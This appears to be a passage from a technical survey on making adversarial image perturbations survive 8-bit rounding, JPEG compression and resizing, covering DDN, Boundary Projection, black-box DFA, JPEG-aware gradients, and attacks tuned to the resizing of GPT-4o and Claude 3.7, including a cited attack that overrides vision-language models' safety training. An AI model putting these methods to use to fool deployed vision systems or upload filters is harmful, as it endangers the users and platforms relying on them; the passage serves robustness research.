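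### Why rounding at every step can stall

Rounding the image after each step lets later steps correct the rounding error, but it can also stop the search. Suppose an attack raises a colour value from 128 in steps of 0.3 grey levels. If the program rounds after every step and continues from the rounded value, the value never leaves 128. The steps add up if the program instead keeps a real-valued copy and rounds only the image it passes to the model.

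| Step | Rounded every time | Stored copy | Image shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 1 | 128.3, rounds to 128 | 128.3 | 128 |
| 2 | 128.3, rounds to 128 | 128.6 | 129 |
| 3 | 128.3, rounds to 128 | 128.9 | 129 |

When rounding erases an update, the image stays the same, so the next gradient is the same too, and an attack with a constant step will never make progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that each erased update wastes an iteration.

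The stored copy raises a mathematical difficulty. Call the copy w. The model sees R(w), and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to w is the gradient at R(w) multiplied by the slope of R. But rounding is a staircase, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the product is zero and the attack gets no direction. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The program rounds normally when it runs the model, but treats the slope of rounding as 1 when it computes the gradient:

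w ← w + α · (gradient of L at R(w))

The attack therefore uses the gradient of the rounded image to update the unrounded copy.

This substitution is inaccurate and can mislead the attack. The model's output doesn't change while a value moves from 128.1 to 128.4, then changes by the effect of a full grey level when the value passes 128.5. If the steps are sign-based and all the same size, the values also cross their rounding thresholds together. In the example above, every value with a non-zero gradient has moved by 0.6 after two steps, so they all round to a full grey level of change at once. The image is then exactly what FGSM would produce with ε = 1. Steps proportional to the gradient avoid this, because the most influential values cross first.

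Recent work also tests much coarser quantisation than 8-bit. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a filter that reduces each colour channel to a few levels to protect DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Adversarial perturbations still survived the filter at 20 levels, spaced about 13 steps apart on the 8-bit scale.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) covers attacks on tokenizers, which turn an image into a sequence of codes by replacing each computed vector with a quantised one. These attacks use the straight-through estimator, so the gradient is the same whether they compute the loss before or after quantisation. But the loss value differs, and APGD uses it to pick its strongest result. Computing the loss before quantisation produced stronger attacks in nearly all cases.

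That comparison is about codes, so it doesn't settle which loss should guide a search over pixels. But to choose the final 8-bit image, the attacker should run the model on each rounded candidate and keep the best one that fools it, because the unrounded copy never reaches the target system.

### Quantised DDN

DDN, the minimum-distortion attack from Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, can round the image in every iteration. It avoids C&W's expensive search for the constant c by controlling the perturbation's length directly:

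1. Take a step of length α along the gradient.
2. If the current image already fools the model, cut the allowed length by 5%. Otherwise, raise it by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to the allowed length.
4. Clip the values to the valid range and round them to whole grey levels.

At the end, DDN returns the successful image with the lowest distortion.

The 5% comes from 8-bit encoding. The smallest possible change to a file is one grey level in one colour value, a length of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the attack rounds, it has to be able to get below 1.5/255. Starting from a length of 1, with a cut of γ in each of K iterations, this requires

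(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255

For K = 100, γ comes to about 0.05.

Rony and colleagues tested DDN on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly. With 100 iterations, DDN fooled the network on 99.6% of them in just under 10 minutes, with a mean distortion of 0.19 grey levels. With 300 iterations, it reached 100% with a mean distortion of 0.18. Their version of C&W, without rounding, also reached 100%, but its mean distortion was 0.23 and it took more than 35 hours. DDN therefore produced less distortion, even though only its images were restricted to whole-number pixel values. This advantage is less certain than it looks, because Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distortion of 0.16 for the same kind of attack on other images.

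Rounding still interferes with the search. DDN shortens its steps from a distortion of about 0.49 grey levels to 0.005 on an Inception-sized image. In the version Bonnet and colleagues describe, each step starts from the rounded image. Under the normal model, a step below 0.1 grey levels has practically no effect after rounding, and in a 100-iteration run the steps fall below that size after about 71 iterations. The algorithm Rony and colleagues print avoids this problem by carrying the unrounded perturbation forward.

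Bonnet and colleagues focus on the length schedule. Suppose a perturbation changes some values by exactly one grey level and fools the model, so DDN cuts the allowed length by 5%. Each change becomes 0.95, which rounds back to 1, so the perturbation doesn't shrink. If the allowed length keeps falling and the gradient steps are too small to matter, the rounded perturbation stays the same for 13 cuts. At the fourteenth, each change becomes 0.49 and rounds to 0, so the whole perturbation disappears.

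Their replacement is guided rounding with a different search for λ. The search looks for the λ that gives the scheduled distortion, rather than the smallest λ that fools the model. It stops just above the scheduled distortion if the last image failed to fool the model, and just below it if the last image succeeded. The search only measures distortion, so it never runs the model.

Bonnet and colleagues compared three versions of DDN on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, allowing 100 gradients per image. DDN with plain rounding in every iteration did worst, unrounded DDN followed by guided rounding did better, and DDN with the new rule in every iteration did best. They present the last version as a proof of concept. The test put DDN at a disadvantage, because they split the 100 gradients between two runs with different step sizes. Each run had only 50 iterations, half the smallest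 number Rony and colleagues used.

### Boundary Projection

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, Boundary Projection (BP), to move along the decision boundary most of the time. DDN uses up iterations swinging back and forth across it.

BP first takes growing steps along the gradient until the label changes. On ImageNet, this takes an average of 3 iterations out of 20, or 8 out of 100. It then refines the image in one of two ways:

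- If the image fools the model, BP reduces the distortion while moving at right angles to the gradient. To a first approximation, moving in that direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the image should stay adversarial.
- If the image doesn't fool the model, BP moves along the gradient to make the attack stronger and lets the distortion grow by a limited amount.

A factor that rises from 0.7 towards 1 controls both moves. Early on, BP may cut the distortion by almost 30% in one step, and near the end by very little.

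Rounding would change these lengths, so BP adjusts each update first. When the image is adversarial, BP scales the update until the rounded image has the intended distortion. When it isn't, BP lengthens any update shorter than 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, because rounding would probably erase it. This minimum looks too low, because on an Inception-sized image it corresponds to a distortion of only 0.05 grey levels. A value must change by about half a grey level to survive rounding, which is 10 standard deviations here, so rounding would still erase a normally distributed update. The minimum can help only if the gradient is concentrated in relatively few values.

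Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of rounding in BP, all of which fooled Inception v3 on every image. With 100 gradients, rounding only at the end gave a mean distortion of 0.70 grey levels. Rounding in every iteration reduced this to 0.16, and also adjusting the updates reduced it to 0.14. With 20 gradients, the figures were 0.71, 0.20 and 0.17. Most of the gain comes from rounding in every iteration, which lets later steps compensate for the rounding.

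They also ran several attacks on ImageNet with and without the whole-number constraint. The last column of the table counts only images that an attack changed by 0.49 grey levels or less.

| Attack and gradients per image | Mean distortion: real-valued → 8-bit | Fooled within 0.49 grey levels: real-valued → 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (Euclidean), 100 | 0.55 → 0.91 | 61% → 0% |
| C&W, 100 | 0.67 → 0.84 | 23% → 0% |
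| DDN, 20 | 0.37 → 0.58 | 95% → 5% |
| DDN, 100 | 0.14 → 0.21 | 99% → 97% |
| BP, 20 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 100% → 96% |
| BP, 100 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 100% → 100% |

PGD and C&W, which don't round during their searches, fail at this distortion only when the image must be 8-bit. Without the distortion limit, both still fooled the network on every image. C&W's success rate was only 10% in Bu and colleagues' audit, probably because a search as short as this one stops with a larger perturbation (0.67 grey levels, against 0.31 in the audit).

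DDN with 20 iterations rounds at every iteration and still falls from 95% to 5%, so frequent rounding isn't enough if the search ends too soon. The constraint increases even BP's distortion by about three quarters. This is consistent with the linear example, where requiring whole pixel values adds the most distortion when the real-valued perturbation is smallest.

BP isn't always the best attack. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 97% of images no matter how many gradients it computed, while DDN reached 100% with 100 gradients and less distortion.

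### Searching among whole-number images without gradients

BP and DDN need gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Bu and colleagues built a black-box attack, DFA (Derivative-Free Attack), that tries only images with whole-number pixel values. It needs the model's probability for every label but doesn't need the normalisation formula, since it submits ordinary pixel values.

DFA scores each candidate perturbation by how far it is from success. A successful candidate scores 0. In a targeted attack, an unsuccessful candidate scores 1 minus the target label's probability. In an untargeted attack, it scores 1 minus the second-highest probability, so the score falls as another label's probability approaches that of the correct label.

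The search starts with five random perturbations, whose entries are whole numbers between −ε and ε, and ranks them by score. The best two are "positive" examples and the other three "negative". Each round then creates three new candidates as follows:

1. Copy one of the positive perturbations, chosen at random.
2. Pick 10 of its entries at random.
3. For each of these entries, narrow the range of allowed values by moving away from the side where most of the negative examples lie.
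4. Draw a new whole number from the narrowed range.

Suppose ε is 20 and, at some position, the positive perturbation is 4 and the negative ones are −3, 9 and 12. Two of the three negative values are higher than 4, so DFA lowers the upper limit to a random whole number between 4 and 9, say 7. It then draws the new value from −20 to 7. After creating each candidate, DFA restores the full range to keep the search from narrowing too early to a poor region. It pools the new candidates with the old ones, keeps the best five and repeats.

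In Bu and colleagues' example, the attack took 388 rounds to make Inception v3 classify a photograph of a flamingo as a "hook". With three queries per round and five at the start, that is about 1,170 queries. To save queries on ImageNet, DFA searches for a perturbation on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, then enlarges it to full size. Enlarging blends neighbouring values, so the program has to convert them back to whole numbers before it submits the image.

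The table compares DFA with other black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures. Success means the whole-number image fooled Inception v3. Most attacks could change each value by at most 10 grey levels, while ZOO and its more query-efficient relative AutoZOOM had a looser Euclidean limit.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 4,746 | 96% | 12,740 |
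| GenAttack | 93% | 4,008 | 84% | 12,369 |
| NES-PGD | 77% | 4,741 | 47% | 13,421 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 2,224 | 43% | 14,322 |
| Bandits | 12% | 4,595 | – | – |
| ZOO | 5% | 85,368 | 5% | 203,683 |

The reported query counts understate how many queries DFA's rivals need, because Bu and colleagues counted DFA's queries up to a working whole-number image but the others' only up to a real-valued one. In the targeted test, NES-PGD used 13,421 queries per image and 47% of the results survived conversion, so each working whole-number image took about 28,600 queries. The same calculation gives about 14,700 for GenAttack. DFA therefore needs modestly fewer queries than GenAttack and far fewer than NES-PGD.

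DFA's perturbations are far larger than those of the white-box attacks. Its untargeted perturbations averaged about 4 grey levels, though this was smaller than any rival's except ZOO's. Bu and colleagues also tested DFA against the winning defence from the 2017 NIPS contest, allowing changes of up to 32 grey levels, and it fooled the defence on all 100 images. That limit was twice the largest used in the contest, so the result doesn't show that DFA would have beaten the defence under the contest's rules.

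### Compared with rounding afterwards

A white-box attacker who rounds to the nearest level at the end gets much worse results than one who rounds during the search. For BP, the distortions were 0.70 and 0.14, respectively. Guided rounding narrows that gap. In Bonnet and colleagues' test of DDN, rounding once with a good rule beat rounding every time with a poor one, so the choice of rounding rule can matter more than when the attack rounds.

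Guided rounding and the gradient rounding in *DMS* both work with existing attack software. An attacker who is free to choose the attack can do slightly better by building a good rounding rule into it, and may also save time. BP's 20 gradients take about as much compute as 40 runs of the classifier. That is twice the compute of guided rounding alone, but guided rounding follows an attack that may already have used 100 gradients. No experiment directly compares BP with PGD or C&W followed by guided rounding on the same images and network, so the difference in distortion between them is uncertain.

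An attacker with a fixed budget of several grey levels doesn't need these methods, because whole-number steps lose nothing when the image is saved. A black-box attacker has more reason to use whole numbers from the start, since failed conversions waste queries.

A larger margin is the least efficient way to survive rounding, but it also gives some protection against further changes to the file. DDN, BP and guided rounding search for images close to the decision boundary, and DFA stops at the first image that works, so their images may have too little margin to survive a website compressing or resizing them.

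## JPEG compression, resizing and other steps of image export

PNG is lossless, so an image that already has whole-number values comes back from the file unchanged. If the attack still fails, the conversion code, a lossy format such as JPEG, or resizing has changed the values. These steps can alter a colour value by many grey levels.

### Conversion errors in code

An attack usually outputs an array of floating-point numbers, often between 0 and 1, which a few lines of code then convert to whole numbers. The table lists four common mistakes in this conversion.

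| Mistake | Example | Result in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the fraction instead of rounding | 128.9 becomes 128 | Fractional values all fall, by half a grey level on average |
| Not clipping | 256 becomes 0 | Scattered pixels jump to the opposite extreme |
| Not rescaling from the 0-to-1 scale | 0.7 becomes 0 | The image turns almost entirely black |
| Mixing up the channel order | Red 200, blue 50 becomes red 50, blue 200 | The colours change, and red changes land on blue |

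Truncating pixel values to integers can undo even an attack that changes pixels by whole grey levels, because floating-point arithmetic may leave a value just below the intended integer.

Common Python libraries differ in how they convert pixel values to integers and how they order color channels. NumPy, which handles numerical arrays, drops the fraction when it converts floating-point numbers to integers. In Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, save_image adds a half before converting, which rounds to the nearest level, while ToPILImage truncates. OpenCV orders the channels blue, green, red, and Pillow orders them red, green, blue, so an array passed between them needs reordering.

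Saving an unaltered image and comparing the file with the original catches most of these errors, but it can miss truncation because the original's pixel values are already whole numbers. A better test is to set one value to 128.7 before saving and check that the file contains 129.

Colour profiles can also change the pixel values a model receives. A profile, stored in the image file, defines which physical colours the values stand for. Some programs ignore it and leave the values unchanged, while others convert the image to sRGB, the usual colour space for the web, which changes many of them. A photograph that a phone saved in a wider colour space can therefore reach a model as two different arrays, depending on the software, even though PNG compression is lossless.

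### How JPEG changes an image

JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice. The encoder works in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr.
2. It usually averages the two colour channels over squares of 2 by 2 pixels. This step is called chroma subsampling.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns. The patterns range from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard, and the weights are called coefficients.
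4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table.
5. It rounds the result to the nearest whole number.

The encoder then packs these whole numbers without further loss. To decode the file, a program multiplies each number by its table entry, reverses the other steps, and finally rounds and clips the colour values, so a decoded JPEG also lies on the pixel grid.

In 2017, Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, set out this pipeline for attackers. For a block with values f(x, y), the coefficient of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

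C(u, v) = ¼ · a(u) · a(v) · Σ f(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

where a(0) = 1/√2 and a is 1 for every other frequency. (Their appendix prints 0 instead of 1, which would erase everything except the block's average.) With this scaling, the transform preserves the sum of squares. A perturbation with a distortion of 4 grey levels in the brightness channel therefore has coefficients whose root mean square is also 4.

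Chroma subsampling can remove part of a perturbation before any rounding. Suppose an attack raises the blue value of one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour's by 8. Their Cb values change by +4 and −4, which subsampling averages to zero. Only the change in brightness (Y) remains, and it is less than one grey level because blue contributes 11.4% of Y.

### Which changes disappear

The standard brightness table has entries from 10 to 121. The entry for the uniform pattern is 16, and the entry for the finest pattern, which alternates in both directions, is 99. A quality setting q multiplies the whole table by

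s = 50/q for q below 50, and s = 2 − q/50 otherwise

At JPEG quality 50, the quantization step for the highest frequency is 99. At quality 90, it is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, which encoders round to 20. A coefficient that starts at 0 returns to 0 unless the attack changes it by more than half a step, which is 49.5 at quality 50 and about 10 at quality 90.

To relate these limits to a budget of ε, suppose the attacker devotes a whole block to the finest pattern and changes every colour value by ε, with the same sign as that value's weight in the formula for C. The absolute values of the 64 weights add up to 6.57, so the coefficient changes by 6.57ε.

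| Quality | Step for the uniform pattern | Step for the finest pattern | Smallest ε that moves the finest coefficient from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 198 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 16 | 99 | 7.5 |
| 75 | 8 | 49.5 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

This is the best case for the attacker. Changing each pixel by 8 grey levels with random signs typically changes each coefficient by only 8. At quality 50, that is about a sixth of the limit for the finest pattern, so practically all such changes vanish. At quality 90, about a fifth survive, each enlarged to a full step of 20.

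Low frequencies behave differently because their coefficients are usually large and can lie anywhere between two multiples of the step. With a step of 16, a change of 4 crosses a rounding threshold about one time in four, and the rounded coefficient then changes by 16. Otherwise it stays the same, so the average change is still about 4.

Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each coefficient's magnitude remains after compression in *MetaCloak-JPEG*. At quality 50, about 95% remained for the block average, 80% to 90% for the lowest frequencies, 56.5% for the high frequencies as a whole, and only 15% to 20% for the very highest. They tested only four face photographs. The percentages describe coefficients, so they don't imply that 56.5% of attacks would succeed.

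An attacker therefore has reason to avoid the highest frequencies. A 2023 master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, found that attacks on medium frequencies succeed most for a given perceived change, especially when the target compresses its inputs. It also found that perturbing only the brightness channel, which JPEG doesn't subsample, is more efficient.

The same JPEG quality number can produce different compression in different encoders, because encoders can use their own quantization tables. Default settings also differ. Pillow saves JPEGs at quality 75 and OpenCV at 95, so with the standard luminance table the finest quantization step is 5 in Pillow and 1 in OpenCV. A report that an attack "survives JPEG" means little unless it states the quality, the chroma subsampling and the encoder.

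### Computing gradients through JPEG

The rounding in JPEG blocks the gradient, just as rounding to whole pixel values does. Shin and Song replaced rounding with a curve that stays close to it:

r(t) = round(t) + (t − round(t))³

Here t is a coefficient divided by its table entry. At t = 2.3, the curve's value is 2.027 and its slope is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. The slope is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 at the halfway points, where rounding switches. A coefficient of 4 with a table entry of 99 has t = 0.04 and a slope of about 0.005, so it has almost no weight in the gradient. The attack instead changes coefficients close to a threshold.

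The experiment tested the idea on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using a real JPEG encoder for the evaluation. Every model first truncated its input to 8 bits. The table shows how often iterated FGSM, with a budget of 7 grey levels, produced the attacker's chosen label.

| JPEG setting used for the gradient | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
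| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The first row gives results for an ordinary attack. Almost all of its images survive conversion to 8 bits, but 90% of them fail at JPEG quality 75, a common setting. The improvement of up to 691 times reported in the abstract compares 69.1% with 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 images. The improvement at quality 75, from 9.6% to 90.5%, is a better guide to how much the method helps.

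The second row is more surprising, since an attack built for heavy compression fails almost completely without compression. One likely reason is that it relies on JPEG to enlarge its changes. With a step of 32, a change of 17 can become 32 after compression, whereas in a PNG it stays at 17. Combining the gradients for several settings avoids this dependence and increases the distortion only slightly, from about 2.6 to 2.9 grey levels.

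Later attackers tried other substitutes for the missing gradient. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Keep It Real*. They attacked a newer ResNet-50 protected by JPEG compression, using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8 grey levels. Without an attack, the protected model classified 70.3% of images correctly.

| How the attack handles JPEG | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60.76% |
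| Compresses the image, then treats JPEG's slope as 1 | 10.01% |
| Uses a smooth approximation of JPEG | 5.19% |
| Uses the gradient of a neural network trained to imitate JPEG | 0.24% |

The choice of substitute matters less if the attacker can use more computation. With 400 steps instead of ten, the smooth approximation reduced accuracy to 0.02% on a sample of 5,000 images. JPEG compression therefore gives this classifier almost no protection from an attacker who knows about it, although it defeats most attacks that don't account for it.

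Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* that neural networks trained to compress images remove perturbations better than JPEG does. *Keep It Real* retested this claim with stronger attacks and found that the advantage is mainly limited to compressors that fill in realistic detail. With one of these, CRDR, accuracy was about 21% after a ten-step attack with the same budget, but it fell to 6.5% after 400 steps. Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from stopping the attack early.

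Attacks on other systems regain less of their effect when they account for compression. *DRIFT* (2026) tests adversarial patches, which alter a small area of an image without tightly limiting the change to each colour value, against models that control simulated robots. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the patches caused failures in 75% to 100% of trials on two of the four sets of tasks. At a quality of about 50 or 60, they succeeded in 0% to 12% of trials on three of the sets. Accounting for JPEG compression when making the patches raised success at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7%. Compression can therefore defeat even a perturbation with large pixel changes, and accounting for it may restore only part of the effect.

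### Choosing the coefficients directly

An attacker who can upload a JPEG can control the rounding instead of leaving it to an encoder. Bonnet and colleagues (2022) extended guided rounding from pixels to JPEG coefficients. They report that the method adds little computation and that the resulting files also challenge defences that rely on a network's robustness to JPEG compression.

The trade-off between distortion and loss is the same as for pixels, but the steps are larger and differ between frequencies. Because the cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, an attacker can calculate the squared error of each choice from the coefficients. The table compares three invented coefficients, ignoring chroma subsampling and clipping. The last column divides the extra squared error by the step to give the minimum gradient that makes the change worthwhile.

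| Original coefficient | Step | Nearest option and squared error | Other option and squared error | Extra error per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10, error 16 | 20, error 36 | 2 |
| 11 | 10 | 10, error 1 | 20, error 81 | 8 |
| 3 | 99 | 0, error 9 | 99, error 9,216 | 93 |

Rounding a coefficient the "wrong" way adds the least error when the coefficient already lies near a halfway point. Changing the high-frequency coefficient in the last row is worthwhile only if its gradient is more than 45 times as steep as that of the first.

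A file built this way loses nothing more if the target only decodes it. The perturbation should also mostly survive recompression with the same quantization table and block positions, because the coefficients are already multiples of that table's steps. Rounding the decoded pixels to whole numbers changes each coefficient by only about 0.3, too little to matter unless the step is close to 1. A different quality setting, or a crop that shifts the image by a few pixels, removes this advantage.

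JPEG compression can also enlarge a perturbation past the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker changes every value in a block by 8, which moves the finest coefficient from 0 to 52.5. At quality 50, compression rounds that coefficient up to 99, and the decoded block can then differ from the compressed original by 24 grey levels. For a fair evaluation, researchers have to state whether the budget applies to the image the attacker submits or to the image the model receives.

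### When the attacker doesn't know the quality setting

Websites don't usually publish their compression settings. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) presents RCW, a version of the C&W attack that adapts to the setting. RCW queries the target system once per image and searches for the quality value that best suits the attack. The paper compares it with plain C&W and with a version that includes a JPEG approximation at one fixed quality, apparently 80.

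| Attack | Average distortion | Success at quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.0665 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| C&W with JPEG at a fixed quality | 0.0684 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| RCW | 0.1210 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

At quality 90, the attack with a fixed setting did worse than plain C&W, which ignores compression. Milder compression isn't necessarily easier to survive, because the rounding thresholds lie in different places. RCW reached about 65% at all three settings, but its perturbations were nearly twice as large, so some of its gain may come from their size.

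*MetaCloak-JPEG* perturbs photographs to stop DreamBooth, a technique for fine-tuning an image generator, from learning a person's face, which it can otherwise do from four to eight photographs. The perturbation has to survive compression by a social network before anyone downloads the picture. Because the compression setting is uncertain, the program compresses most of its training samples at random qualities, starting at 95 and gradually extending the range down to 50. It uses the straight-through estimator to compute gradients through the compression step.

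Fardin and colleagues report a survival score of 91.3%, up from about 35% without this training. The score is

√(cos θ × min(1, length after / length before))

where θ is the angle between the perturbation before and after compression. The square root makes the score look higher than the quantity inside it, which rose from about 0.12 to 0.83. That is still a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the protection works. The team didn't run DreamBooth on the protected pictures. They measured a training loss on four images, where the random variation was often as large as the average gain over an earlier method, PhotoGuard. The results table even contains a leftover instruction to fill in the exact numbers. Nor is the method the first to send gradients through JPEG, as the paper claims, since Shin and Song did so in 2017.

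### Compressing before or after the attack

The effect of JPEG compression depends on whether it comes before or after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 with 79.26% accuracy on unaltered images. The FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%. When the team compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy fell to 8.46%. The second order is common in practice, since an attacker may download a JPEG photograph, alter it and save the result as a PNG.

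Compressing images before an attack appears to make a classifier only slightly easier to attack, although Evans and colleagues conclude that it makes it much easier. Some effect is plausible because compression removes detail that the classifier needs. In their separate comparison at equal budgets, FGSM left an accuracy of 10.03% without prior compression and 8.46% with it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The 23.38% figure is close to their result for a smaller budget, so the larger gap probably comes from comparing attacks of different strengths. Their finding that compression after an attack restores some accuracy agrees with the other studies.

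### Resizing and the gap between tensor and file

Many systems resize an upload before they normalise it. If p is the list of pixel values in the file, A stands for resizing and N for normalisation, the network receives

t = N(A · p)

Attack programs often change the input tensor t directly. To use the result, the attacker needs an image file that the preprocessing pipeline converts to t, and saving t as an image doesn't always produce one. For example, a common ImageNet pipeline scales an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and then crops the central 224 by 224 pixels. If the saved image is already 224 by 224, the pipeline enlarges it, which blends neighbouring values, and then trims its edges, so the network receives a tensor different from t.

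Shrinking an image can erase a perturbation completely. If a system halves an image's width and height by averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels, a perturbation stored in the file as a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard of +8 and −8 grey levels averages to zero. A uniform change of +2 is preserved.

The remedy is to optimise the file's pixels instead of the tensor. Resizing is a weighted average, so its gradient is easy to compute:

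gradient for the file = Aᵀ · gradient for the resized image

Each pixel in the file receives a gradient proportional to its weight in the average, so a pixel that the resizing method skips receives none.

Working on a larger file can even loosen the 8-bit constraint. In the same example, raising one of the four pixels by one grey level raises the average by 0.25, so the attacker can change the resized image in steps of a quarter of a grey level. The network receives these fractions if the program resizes a floating-point array. But Pillow returns an 8-bit image when it resizes an ordinary colour picture, so 128.25 is rounded back to 128.

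Resizing methods also differ in how they blend pixels, so an attack should use the same one as the target. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a sound procedure for cases where the real software blocks gradients. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, it computes the perturbation using a replacement for the resizing and normalisation steps that allows gradients. It then tests the image with the original software, so the result includes any loss in attack success caused by differences between the two. To show that the attack works from a saved file, the tester also needs to save and reload the image before this final test.

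### Why surviving one path says little about another

Two systems can resize the same file differently, so an image may fool one and not the other even if the same tensor would fool both. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference in *Steal the Patch Size*. They asked GPT-4o to count the cells in coloured grids of many sizes and, from the sizes at which it failed, inferred that it scaled every picture to 512 by 512 pixels. Claude 3.7 appeared to keep pictures closer to their original resolution. A small version of this test costs roughly $10 to $50 in queries.

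They then computed perturbations on three public models, with a budget of 8 grey levels, and optimised them to succeed after one system's resizing and fail after the other's. The table shows how often each model named the attacker's chosen object on the 1,000 pictures from the 2017 NIPS contest.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the resizing | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o, away from Claude 3.7 | 86.5% | 4.5% |
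| Aimed at Claude 3.7, away from GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Tuning the image to a particular resizing method changed the success rates by 5 to 16 percentage points. This doesn't explain most of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which was already 65 points without such tuning. The two models differ, and the three public models may resemble GPT-4o more closely. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

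Export can also create adversarial examples. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes images that a model classifies correctly until scaling or JPEG compression makes them adversarial. For robust models, the average fooling rate after this processing reached 96.3%. A filter that checks an upload before the website compresses it could therefore approve a picture that fools the next model, so the filter needs to check the compressed and resized version that the next model will receive.

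## 8-bit images in attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words. Rounding the image to 8 bits may matter more here than it does for a classifier, because each word of the answer depends on the words before it, so a tiny change in the image that alters one word can alter everything that follows. But it may also matter less, because most attacks on these models can change each pixel value by up to 8 or 16 grey levels, and rounding moves a value by at most half a grey level.

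### A margin for every word

A vision-language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, it outputs the token with the highest logit. The margin at that position is the difference between the highest logit and the second highest, so a 200-token answer has 200 margins, while a classifier's answer has one.

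Suppose rounding changes each token with probability 0.5%, independently of the others. A one-token answer then stays the same 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token description stays word for word the same only 37% of the time. Rounding would therefore defeat most attacks that need the exact 200-token text, but far fewer that only need the model to report a cat, because a description can change its wording and still mention the cat.

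The best measurements of such near-ties come from text models, where the rounding happens in the arithmetic. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight binary digits of precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varies only the batch size, the number of inputs a computer processes together, which can change how sums are rounded. In bfloat16, the first token differed in 2.1% of cases, and 25% of the texts had diverged by the twentieth token. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 5,610 texts per model changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's outputs on mathematics problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small chat model gave identical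 answers in two different 16-bit formats on only about 41% of prompts.

These rates show that a very small disturbance can change a long text. They don't apply to images, because saving an image rounds each pixel value once, while arithmetic rounding recurs in every layer and at every token.

The number format also affects how finely a "real-valued" attack can change pixel values. Float32 has far finer steps than one grey level, but bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, almost exactly one grey level on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting an image on that scale to bfloat16 discards most fractions of a grey level in the brighter half of the range before they reach the network. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spacing is half a grey level at the extremes and finer in the middle. An attack run in bfloat16 has therefore already undergone part of the rounding that saving as an 8-bit image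 would impose.

### Large budgets and thin margins

Rounding to 8 bits changes a pixel value by at most half a grey level, a sixteenth of a budget of 8. As with classifiers, though, even with a large budget, rounding can break an attack that stops as soon as the model produces the wanted words. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025), which is about overriding safety training, noted that saving and reloading an image could break the effect.

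Vision-language models often answer by thin margins, so small edits to an image can change their answers even without an attacker. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that shifting an image by a few pixels often changed the answers of models that included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), shifting an image, or padding and cropping it, changed at least one answer for 16% to 17% of images, and 37.6% of images had an answer that changed under at least one of the harmless edits tested. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that barely visible differences in JPEG quality changed the ranking of models on some leaderboards. All these edits can change pixel values by much more than half a grey level, so the results are evidence of thin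 margins but only indirect evidence about rounding.
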